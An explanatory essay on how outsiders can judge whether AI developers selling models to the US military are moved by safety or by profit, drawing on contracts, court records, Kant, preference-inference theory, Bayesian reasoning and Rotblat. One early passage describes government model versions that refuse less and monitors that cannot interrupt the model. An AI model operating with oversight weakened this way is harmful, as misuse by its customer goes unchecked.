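# Judging safety motives when AI developers sell to militaries

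## What AI developers sell to armed forces, and what counts as a motive

AI developers, also called labs, are companies that train large general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Several of them sell these models to armed forces and intelligence agencies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both do so, as do Google, with its Gemini models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with Grok. Some of these companies say they exist to make AI safe or beneficial. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose declared purpose was that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic makes the dangers of AI a major part of its public identity.

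Defenders of these sales argue that a careful company does more good by supplying armed forces than by staying out. Critics suspect that companies talk about safety to make an ordinary defence business look better. Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, so they have to infer them from contracts, public statements, court records and what the companies do when a choice requires them to give something up. Most of that evidence concerns one customer, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

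### The products and the routes

The simplest product AI developers sell to armed forces is access to a model. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, is available to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The War Department counted over 1.3 million users in its first five months. Staff type in questions or upload documents, and much of this is office work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the military edition of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms.

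Developers also sell adapted versions of their models, because a commercial model will decline some requests that an intelligence analyst has good reason to make. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less" when they handle classified information, and they work better with intelligence documents and with languages that matter to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a difference in supervision. Safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, whereas the monitor on Claude Gov cannot interrupt the model, and it records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the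 company has far less control over what happens after delivery.

The rest of what developers sell is staff support and advice. xAI (2025) offers government customers security-cleared engineers and custom models for particular missions. OpenAI (2025) lists hands-on support and early information about upcoming products. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained by suing the government. It reports that the companies comment on Pentagon AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models, and can receive briefings on missions and threats in return. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet that a company forecasting the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest. Her objection matters for judging motives because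 a safety-minded seller might do the most good through advice, which is also how any seller can do the most to expand its own market.

Models reach the military by several routes. GenAI.mil is a fairly direct one, in which the developer supplies a government edition and staff chat with it. Classified work has more often gone through intermediaries. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced that intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on servers that Amazon Web Services supports. An analyst's question goes to Palantir's program, which passes it to Claude, so Anthropic deals with the analyst only indirectly. That system was accredited for Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Reuters reported that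 OpenAI signed a deal in March 2026 to sell through Amazon's cloud as well. Google Cloud can act as its own intermediary because it has secret-level authorization for its own servers, including an appliance with no connection to outside networks. Defence contractors also build Claude into their own products.

The route affects what a seller can know. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technologically nor directly see how the Pentagon used its model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for classified work, in which the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software around it, and cleared staff take part. OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that the customer respects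 its limits. If the description is accurate, OpenAI has less excuse than Anthropic had for not knowing what its customer does.

### A common starting point

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had already announced its award in June. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little prompting. The ceiling is the maximum the government may pay under each award. It committed only $1,999,998 to Google at signing, according to a notice reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

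The awards are a useful baseline because four companies accepted contracts with the same customer and the same ceiling in the same summer, but gave different reasons. Anthropic spoke of responsible deployment and of democracies keeping a technological lead "to protect against authoritarian misuse". OpenAI stressed administration, health care for service members and cyber defence. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) cited a commitment to innovative technology across the defence sector. xAI gave patriotic reasons and a mission of human understanding, but no safety reason. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop two limits on use. Two federal courts have reached opposite results about that exclusion under different statutes.

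### The dual-use dilemma

These models are dual-use, meaning the same product serves civilian and military purposes, or helpful and harmful ones. A model that summarises documents can summarise a supplier's invoices, a foreign general's messages or the file on a person whom someone proposes to kill. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the 2026 bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Only training, technical controls or contract terms can separate these uses of a general-purpose model, and each can fail.

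A developer that claims a safety motive therefore adds to safety risks by selling to armed forces. Language models make mistakes and sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. Surveillance raises a different worry, because the harm comes from models that work well. Amodei points out that the US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could automatically combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale.

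Refusing to sell could also make the world less safe, if Amodei and OpenAI are right that democracies need strong AI because their adversaries will have it. Other vendors may also replace a company that refuses. When Anthropic insisted on its limits in February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a senior official's estimate that about 90% of classified systems had moved to other vendors by September. Users of Maven, a Palantir system for military operations, had switched to ChatGPT and Grok.

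That outcome supports the argument that if a careful company refuses to sell, someone else will. If a rival would make the sale instead, refusing prevents little harm, but selling also adds little to national defence. The safety case for selling then depends on what this company offers that the rival would not, such as a more reliable model or tighter limits on use. Claims of tighter limits are hard to believe when the seller cannot see how the customer behaves. A company that cares only about revenue can make the same argument, so the argument shows almost nothing about a company's motive, even when it is sound.

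### Motive, intention, stated reason and effect

Suppose a company sells an army a translation model for use at checkpoints. The company's intention is what it means to achieve, which is for soldiers to understand the drivers they stop. Its motive is what moves it to make the sale, which might be preventing panicked shootings or earning the fee. Its stated reason is the justification it gives in public, and a press release could well emphasize the shootings and omit the fee. The effect is whatever follows, which might include fewer drivers dying or the army using the model in interrogations.

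Two companies could have the same intention but different motives, and either could produce the good effect or the bad one. A stated reason can be a lie, but it can also be true and have no effect on the decision. The managers may sincerely believe that translation saves lives but would have sold the model even without that belief. "Safety motive" therefore needs a demanding definition: a wish to reduce serious harm from AI that would change what the company does, even to its own disadvantage. Managers whose belief made no difference to the sale don't have a safety motive under this definition, even if they are sincere.

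Another reason effects are a poor guide to motives is that the seller may not know the effects. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he did not know. The answer would tell us about an effect of the sale, but we would learn more about the company's motive from how hard it tried to find out.

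### Three questions that get merged

People arguing about military sales often shift between three questions that can have different answers: whether the company's conduct is consistent with its claim, whether the claimed motive caused the conduct, and whether the company will act the same way next time.

A company's conduct is consistent with its stated reason if it is what that reason would lead us to expect. Consistency is stronger evidence when the stated reason rules out more conduct. xAI describes support for "the critical missions of the United States Government" as a key part of its own mission, and almost any sale to the Pentagon would be consistent with that. Anthropic and OpenAI have named uses that they will not allow, so selling for those uses would contradict their claims. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, thinks the contract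 records already cast doubt on those claims. Goodfriend told The Intercept that the labs kept proclaiming red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had agreed to build "autonomous systems" for the military. That is a fair reason to look harder, but it is not yet a contradiction, because the companies' limits concern weapons that act without human control, and "autonomous systems" can include a supply drone or a program that patches computers.

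Causation is harder to establish. The checkpoint company's sale was consistent with a wish to save lives, but the fee alone might have been enough reason to sell. If the safety motive caused the sale, then the company would not have sold without that motive, with everything else the same, and nobody observed that case.

Whether a company is motivated by safety does not settle whether it will keep a restriction. Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons is largely that today's models are not reliable enough and that proper guardrails do not yet exist; the same statement allows that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. A company that sincerely held this view might drop the restriction once the models improved and the guardrails were in place, without any change in motive. The case against mass domestic surveillance is different, because a more capable model makes the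 problem worse. The same motive can therefore lead a company to refuse both uses now, yet support a different forecast for each. A purely commercial company might also keep a restriction for years because dropping it would cause engineers to resign or customers to leave. An official or a citizen who only needs to know what the company will do may find that kind of motive good enough for as long as the incentive lasts.

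### The rival explanations

Most of what people say about these companies' motives fits one of four hypotheses: the motive is mainly safety, mainly commercial, mainly national or political loyalty, or mixed. The main motive is the one that would prevail if they conflicted, which may not be the one the company mentions most.

If safety is the stronger motive, a company should give up revenue or access when a sale would raise the risk of serious harm, and it should pay for precautions that no outsider would notice. If commerce is the stronger motive, the company's restrictions should cluster where they cost little or help its reputation and recruitment, and they should weaken as they cost more. The sums in the 2025 awards are not evidence against a commercial motive, because an early foothold with a customer whose annual budget is close to a trillion dollars could be worth far more than the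 contract that secured it.

Loyalty to a country and loyalty to the government of the day are different motives, and they can conflict. xAI wrote of wanting to "contribute back to the country". When the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, took on Grok in September 2025, GSA (2025) quoted Musk thanking "President Trump and his administration". The remark is equally consistent with political loyalty and with politeness to a customer. Anthropic declares its devotion to national defence but has defied the administration, so simple political loyalty fits it poorly, though loyalty to the country remains a possible motive.

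Anthropic's patriotic and safety reasons are nearly the same. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The company says this went against its short-term commercial interest. Fear of what autocracies would do with AI could explain the decision, but national allegiance could explain it equally well. To separate the two motives, we would need a case where a sale would help the United States but also make AI more dangerous.

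The mixed hypothesis is the most believable before anyone looks at the evidence, since few organisations do anything for only one reason. It is also the easiest to abuse, because it fits every outcome unless its supporters say which motive gives way under pressure and roughly how much pressure that takes.

People within a company may have different motives for the same sale. Founders may care about safety while investors want a return, and a board may approve a deal for reasons that neither group shares. Staff can also disagree openly with their employer. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities in March 2026, two weeks after OpenAI had concluded its own classified deal. It is unclear whether a company can have a motive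 beyond those of its members, but for a particular sale it is practical to ask who had the power to approve or block it and what their reasons were. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally exchanged draft terms with the Pentagon in the 2026 negotiations, so his reasons matter a great deal in that case. In an ordinary contract, the people doing the work may be a public-sector sales team whose job is to win business, acting with permission that the founders gave for other reasons.

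## Why the same conduct fits several motives

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same price, so that a child pays no more than an experienced buyer. The shopkeeper may do this because it is honest, or because a shop in a busy town loses trade once people hear that it cheats children. The prices are the same either way, so a customer cannot tell the motive from them.

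Kant distinguished acting in conformity with duty, which concerns only what a person does, from acting from duty, which concerns why. Fair prices were to the shopkeeper's advantage, so self-interest would have been enough to motivate them, but an honest shopkeeper in the same town would have charged the same prices and made the same profit. Kant therefore concluded too quickly that the shopkeeper's motive was self-interest. He is more careful later in the book, where he holds that experience can never settle with complete certainty whether even one dutiful act rested on moral grounds alone.

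Kant thought that good conduct with the wrong motive is "contingent and precarious". Suppose a shopkeeper charges children fair prices only to keep his customers. If he moves to a harbour where every customer sails away the next morning, he loses that reason, whereas an honest shopkeeper would still charge fairly. Similarly, a lab that limits military use of its models because the limits help it recruit engineers would lose that reason if they stopped helping.

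Kant's standard is stricter than necessary for judging an AI developer. He gives no moral credit to people who help others out of natural sympathy. A founder who wants to prevent AI disasters because they love their children would fail Kant's test, but could still have a safety motive.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and a way of choosing

Watching the shopkeeper, for however long, is not enough to find out the motive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and tries to work out what the agent wants. They gave the observer far more information than any journalist has, by assuming complete knowledge of the agent's *policy*, written π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation it could meet.

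The observer has to split this policy into two parts. The *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. The *planner* p is the agent's way of choosing, a rule that takes in a reward function and turns it into a policy. All of the agent's intelligence and all of its biases belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

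$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same policy. Any reward function fits any policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

That planner is a bit of a cheat, but a less trivial construction leads to the same trouble. Take any planner p and define its negative, −p, as the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat the opposite one, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. If p and R explain the behaviour, then −p and −R explain it too, because

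$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

A lab that wants to prevent disasters and always picks the best action for that goal behaves exactly like a lab that wants disasters but always picks the worst action for causing them. Observing them for longer would not show which is which, because they act the same way in every possible situation.

Nobody believes in the backwards lab, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule it out with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Some silly pairs come very close to this minimum, such as an agent that wants nothing and mechanically follows π, or an agent whose only wish is to do whatever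 π prescribes. Each needs only a few lines of code on top of π. Turning a sensible explanation into its backwards twin takes only two changes of sign, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to include the strength of each of the agent's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how a person chooses would have to include many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, which they support with reasons but don't prove. They also assume a programming language in which basic operations are short to write, because almost anything can count as simple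 in a contrived language.

The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what agents tend to want, or how well they choose, that observation alone cannot supply. A common one in this field is that the agent is noisily rational: it picks better options more often and makes its mistakes at random. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and because they make much the same ones, their judgments of each other often agree.

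A lab that signs a military contract may want to reduce harm and believe that a careful supplier will restrain the customer. It may instead want revenue and have calculated that the contract will be profitable. Or it may want to reduce harm but have chosen badly, perhaps because no manager asked who would enforce the limits on use. A critic who says that such clever people must have foreseen the harm assumes that the lab planned competently, while a defender who calls the harm an honest mistake assumes that it planned poorly. The contract doesn't show which assumption is right, so they would do better to argue about it directly, with evidence about what the managers knew and how they had handled earlier decisions.

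The theorem covers every logically possible planner, but ordinary assumptions about people rule out nearly all of them, including the backwards lab. They don't rule out the competent cynic or the well-meaning bungler, because both are common. Outsiders also see only a handful of decisions rather than a complete policy, though more cases do help with that.

### What the company believed

Many economists have avoided the question of motive by defining preference in terms of choice. In revealed preference theory, a person who chooses one thing when another is available is said to prefer it, and the person's "utility" is just a set of numbers that summarises such choices. Sen (1977) objected in *Rational Fools* that, under these definitions, anyone who chooses consistently appears to maximise their own utility, whether they are a single-minded egoist or a "raving altruist".

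Signing a defence contract doesn't show that a lab acted out of self-interest. If we inferred self-interest from the fact that the lab chose to sign, we would have to call a charity's choices self-interested too. Sen's view was that a choice can be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare may be only one. Another is what he called commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains that a person who acts on a commitment chooses something that leads to an outcome they do not subjectively prefer. For example, a manager who turns down a surveillance contract on principle might end up poorer and feel worse.

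Conduct also depends on beliefs, which may be mistaken. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, credits this point to the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman and illustrates it with Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will wrongly predict what Sam orders next. Likewise, a lab may sign a contract because its lawyers believe the limits on use will hold. If they are mistaken, the signature does not show that the lab was willing to supply unlimited use, and the lab may well pull out when it discovers the mistake.

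In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a difference in beliefs completely hides a difference in goals. Alice holds a full house, and only one possible hand would beat it. Bob has been betting as though he has that hand. Alice calls. If she wants the money, she calls because she has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the winning hand. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she calls because she has taken his confidence as a sign that he does have it. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. We could learn much more about her goal from a round in which she already knew Bob's cards, because we would know what she believed.

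A contract renewal can be better evidence of a lab's motives than the original contract. When a lab first sells to an army, it can sincerely misjudge what the army will do with the model. If the lab has since learned how the army used the model and renews on the same terms, ignorance can no longer explain its decision.

A company can also change what it accepts without changing its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guest who would stay at a friend's house for tea, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This breaks the usual rules of consistent choice, because adding an unwanted option should not make tea less attractive. But the guest learned something about the friend from the new offer. Similarly, a lab that sells an army help with paperwork, then withdraws when the army also asks for help choosing targets, may have had the same goals throughout.

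Some choices are also for show. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* points out that an agent may act for hidden strategic reasons, including to conceal its true preferences. A company could turn down a small contract it never much wanted so as to look scrupulous when a large one comes along.

*Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) describes how defenders of revealed preference theory answer Sen. They say the modern theory does not deny that motives exist, so his criticism does not undermine it. This reply is reasonable if the aim is only to summarise how someone chooses, but it is less helpful for forecasting what a lab will do in a new situation because, as Beck argues, such forecasts can depend on getting the chooser's beliefs right.

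### How far one decision should move us

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Here is an invented example. An army offers a firm a contract whose limits on use look hard to enforce. Before the firm answers, we think it equally likely that the firm is safety-led or commercial. We also think that a safety-led firm would refuse with probability 0.6 and a commercial one with probability 0.2. The firm refuses, so

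$$\text{new odds}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.6}{0.2}=3.$$

Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of safety are a probability of 75%.

If refusing also wins customers, because many people would like to buy from a firm that turns armies away, a commercial firm would refuse more often, say with probability 0.4. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and our belief that the firm has a safety motive rises only to 60%. The firm has done the same thing in both cases, but in the second, a firm without the safety motive would be more likely to do it too. That probability is easy to forget when a refusal looks admirable.

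Signing would also have been evidence about the firm's motive. With the original numbers, a safety-led firm signs with probability 0.4 and a commercial firm with probability 0.8, so a signature lowers the probability of a safety motive from 50% to 33%. That drop is substantial, but far too small to show that the firm's safety claims were fraudulent. Someone who initially gave the safety motive a 20% chance should raise it to about 43% after the refusal, so two people can agree on how strongly the refusal favors a safety motive and still disagree about the firm because they started with different estimates.

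The 0.6 in this example also conceals an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point with a formula: the probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over possible planners,

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and it is undefined until someone says how probable each planner is. Beliefs enter the example in the same way. Perhaps half of safety-led firms would trust the contract's limits and refuse with probability 0.3, while the other half would distrust them and refuse with probability 0.9. That averages to 0.6. Suppose we then learn from a leaked memo that this firm distrusted the limits. If distrust is just as common among commercial firms and makes no difference to what they do, the ratio becomes 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5, and the refusal takes us to 82%. If the memo shows that the firm trusted the limits, the ratio is 1.5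 and we only get to 60%. So evidence about what a company believed can matter a great deal, even when it includes nothing about what the company wanted.

We can easily count the same evidence twice. If the firm refuses a second army a month later, multiplying by 3 again gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the firm is safety-led. That is valid only if the two refusals are independent for each kind of firm. They probably aren't, because a firm that has just won praise for refusing would look foolish if it then signed, whatever its motive. If a safety-led firm would now refuse with probability 0.9 and a commercial one with probability 0.75, the second refusal multiplies the odds by only 1.2, giving 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

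A press release about the refusal is even weaker evidence of motive, because almost any firm that refused would issue one. Evidence against a company needs the same caution, since five critical articles that rely on one leaked document are not five separate pieces of evidence.

### Companies, mixed motives and self-deception

The discussion so far has treated the firm as having one mind, which is a simplification. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have motives at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which institutions have no states of mind, although their behaviour can still follow a pattern that looks like preference. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that a corporation itself acts intentionally when people reach a decision through its internal decision structure and for reasons that fit its policies. That structure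 consists of rules about who decides what, together with the policies that decisions must serve.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that group attitudes should also be taken seriously because they can differ from the attitudes of the members. Imagine a board of three directors who agree that the company should sign a military contract only if its limits are enforceable and a less careful rival would otherwise take the work. Ann accepts both claims, Ben accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second. If the board votes on each claim separately, both pass by two to one and the company signs. If it votes directly on whether to sign, the contract fails by two to one, because only Ann is in favour.

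Suppose this board votes on each claim separately, signs, and publishes its reasons. The published reasons are accurate, since a majority accepted each one. But most of the directors think the company shouldn't have signed, so interviewing them one by one would give a misleading picture of why it did. The company's procedure is part of the explanation. A company's motive can usefully be defined as the consideration that its decision process reliably responds to, whoever holds the posts. A founder's private worries about safety are part of that motive only if the procedure lets them change the result.

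A third hypothesis about the invented firm is that it cares about both safety and money and would refuse with probability 0.5. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, then after the refusal there is a 46% chance that the firm is safety-led, a 38% chance that its motives are mixed and a 15% chance that it is purely commercial. The refusal is decent evidence against a purely commercial motive, but it does very little to distinguish a safety-led firm from a mixed one, because a safety-led firm is only 1.2 times as likely to refuse.

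Sometimes a lab's safety argument and its expected profit would each have been enough to lead to a sale. The lab would still have sold if only one of them had been absent. Judged by what would have happened otherwise, then, neither motive made a difference, which seems wrong, since something led to the sale. The sensible response is to look at cases where safety and profit favor different choices, but the company may not know what it would do in them. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, thought that reasons do not come with weights attached, and that people assign the weights as they decide. If so, there may not yet be a fact about which matters more to a company that has never had to choose between safety and a large contract.

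Even the people who made the decision can be wrong about why they made it. Kant observed that people may find no motive but duty even when they examine themselves closely, though hidden self-love may have been the real cause, because they like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they had. Psychologists study a version of this as motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification they find reasonable.

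There are serious arguments for and against selling AI to militaries. A founder whose company needs money can examine the arguments against selling closely and accept the arguments in favour with little scrutiny. The founder then sincerely believes that selling makes the world safer. They hold this belief because selling is profitable, although they never thought about profit while forming it.

A founder's belief in selling to militaries can match the company's financial interest without any bias in the founder. Suppose a hundred people start AI companies and hold a range of honest views about selling to militaries. If investors prefer founders willing to sell, those still in business ten years later will mostly believe in selling, and they may have believed in it from the start.

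Sincerity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A founder who believes the safety argument will make it in private messages as well as in press releases. It is more useful to ask whether the founder would have kept the belief if it had gone against their interests. An incentive to believe something doesn't make it false, though, and incentives can favour refusal too, since some founders enjoy being the one who said no. Kant's suspicion of hidden self-interest, applied without limit, would discredit everybody equally, so it couldn't help anyone compare two companies.

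### Tests that can separate the motives

A useful test picks out conduct that is likely if the company has a safety motive and unlikely if it doesn't. Kant looked for such a case when he imagined a kind man so overwhelmed by grief that other people's troubles no longer touch him, but who helps them anyway. Because the man no longer takes pleasure in helping, Kant thought he must be acting from duty. Each test below removes a rival motive in some way to see whether the conduct continues.

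When a company gives up money or access over a safety concern, a desire for money becomes a less likely explanation of what it did. Economists study such acts as costly signals. The strength of this evidence depends on the loss the company expected when it decided. If a company refuses a customer's terms because it thinks the customer is bluffing, and then loses the contract, it didn't expect that loss. A company may also expect to gain from an apparent sacrifice, as in the example where refusing won customers. Even a real sacrifice is evidence only against motives that would have led the company to avoid it. Pride or political hostility to a government could lead a company to accept the same loss. The absence of a sacrifice isn't necessarily evidence against a company either, because it may never have had to choose.

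Concern for reputation explains good conduct only where someone might find out about it. A shopkeeper alone with a child who can't count gains no reputation by giving correct change. The equivalent for a lab would be building an expensive safeguard into a classified system and never advertising it. But outsiders learn about unobserved conduct only through leaks or court-ordered disclosures, which don't provide a fair sample. Managers who expect leaks will also behave as though they are being watched. A lapse in private can be carelessness, which reflects the company's competence more than its motives.

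If a company sells to an army for a particular reason, it should stop, or at least reconsider, when that reason no longer applies. If it carries on as before, it probably had another reason all along that was enough on its own.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat met this last test during the Second World War. He worked at Los Alamos on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first and he wanted to deter Hitler from using it. According to *Rotblat Account*, it became evident towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project. His reason for being there was gone, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*.

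Fear of a German bomb had also been the main motive of many of Rotblat's colleagues, and he later tried to understand why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right before debating the bomb's use. Others thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

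Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is strong evidence about his motives, because a man driven mainly by curiosity or ambition would have been very unlikely to leave a few months before the first bomb test. He also could not have been seeking applause at the time, because the intelligence chief there insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. A colleague who judged his motive from that explanation in January 1945 would have been wrong, because it was a cover story and the real motive was, if anything, more admirable.

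The colleagues who stayed are harder to judge. Their fear of Germany may have been genuine in 1943, with another motive taking over once that fear had gone. Those who pointed to Japan had a new and serious reason. Outsiders can't know whether they would have found it persuasive without two years of work behind them and the experiment nearly ready, and perhaps the colleagues themselves couldn't know either. A replacement reason should lower our confidence in the original one, especially if it appears just when somebody needs it. But circumstances do change, and people can legitimately respond to them.

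Reasons can also fade over months. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical account, quotes Rotblat as saying that he doubted early on whether his presence was justified, but kept working, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. Someone who checked on him in the summer of 1944 might have concluded that he didn't mean what he said about Germany. Even his own account suggests more than one motive. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies, and he felt this was a betrayal. He published his account forty years after the events, so it depends on his memory and his understanding of himself.

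For AI developers, this test works only if the stated reason could lapse. If a lab says it sells to an army because adversaries are building military AI, a verified agreement between the countries could remove that reason. But if it says it sells to support its government's missions, that reason will last as long as the government does, and no future event would show whether it was sincere. The test also applies to refusals. If a lab says its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and still refuses to supply them once they are reliable, it has another reason, which it may have had from the start or adopted later.

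## Experiments on how people judge a company's motives

People usually judge a company's motives long before they have evidence that could separate one motive from another. In a typical psychology experiment on how people judge motives, two groups read about the same conduct with one detail changed, such as whether the person had a choice, and then estimate what the person really thought.

### Essays written to order

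Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's true attitude. The exam question, shown above the answer, either let the writer choose a side or told the writer which side to take. The students' estimates were on a scale from 10 (strongly anti-Castro) to 70 (strongly pro-Castro).

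When the author had chosen the side, the average estimate was 59.6 for a pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for an anti-Castro one. When the instructor had chosen it, the students should have treated the essay as much weaker evidence of the author's views. They only partly allowed for this, with average estimates of 44.1 and 22.9.

Some of them may not have noticed the instruction, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment, in which 97 students read a speech by a college debater. Students who read a pro-Castro speech assigned by the debater's team adviser understood that the debater had little choice, rating the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. They still rated the debater's attitude as more pro-Castro (41.3) than other students rated that of a debater assigned the anti-Castro side (23.7). Having students first write an assigned speech themselves made no systematic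 difference. A third experiment, with taped speeches about racial segregation, gave much the same result, even though the students heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments.

A lab that signs a military contract under threat is in roughly the debater's position. Observers will tend to conclude that it approves of the terms.

Some debaters hedged, giving arguments for both sides. Students rated a hedging debater as more pro-Castro if the adviser had ordered an attack on Castro (about 40) than a defence (33). They took hedging as a sign of opposition to the order. A lab that signs the government's terms while airing its misgivings will probably benefit from the same inference, and it may deserve to. But airing misgivings is also an easy way to placate unhappy staff.

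### How far a constraint should lower belief

These students seemed to apply the psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle too weakly. Under this principle, the role of a cause is "discounted if other plausible causes are also present" (quoted in DiVitto and McArthur, 1978). For example, if a carmaker recalls a faulty model after a regulator orders it to, the order explains the recall, so we have less reason to attribute it to the carmaker's conscience.

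Kelley's principle doesn't specify how far belief should fall. In an influential 1995 review, Gilbert and Malone treated the belief that remained as a mistake. They called it the correspondence bias, in which people infer a matching disposition from behaviour "even when a logical analysis suggests they should not". Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, accept that many experiments have reproduced the result, but deny that it must be a mistake. An order makes an essay worthless as evidence of the writer's views only if everybody obeys such orders. When another researcher told students to write in support of a controversial school policy, only about two thirds complied. Those who comply are probably somewhat more sympathetic to the position than those who refuse.

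Walker and colleagues express this with a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that someone acts, *s* the pressure from the situation and *d* the person's own leaning, with positive numbers favouring the act. Then

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}=s+d.$$

In an invented example, half of all labs like an army's terms (*d* = 2) and half dislike them (*d* = −2). Without any pressure, 88% of the labs that like the terms sign, and so do 12% of those that dislike them, so there is an 88% chance that a lab that signs likes the terms. If the army threatens to punish refusal, adding pressure of *s* = 2, the proportions who sign rise to 98% and 50%, and that chance falls to 66%. With *s* = 6, almost every lab signs, so a signature is almost no evidence of whether a lab likes the terms.

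The threat makes a refusal stronger evidence of what the lab thinks of the terms, even though it makes a signature weaker evidence. At *s* = 2, only 2% of the labs that like the terms refuse, compared with 50% of those that dislike them, so a lab that refuses has a 97% chance of disliking the terms. Without pressure, the chance would have been 88%. The threat doesn't make a refusal stronger evidence of why the lab dislikes them.

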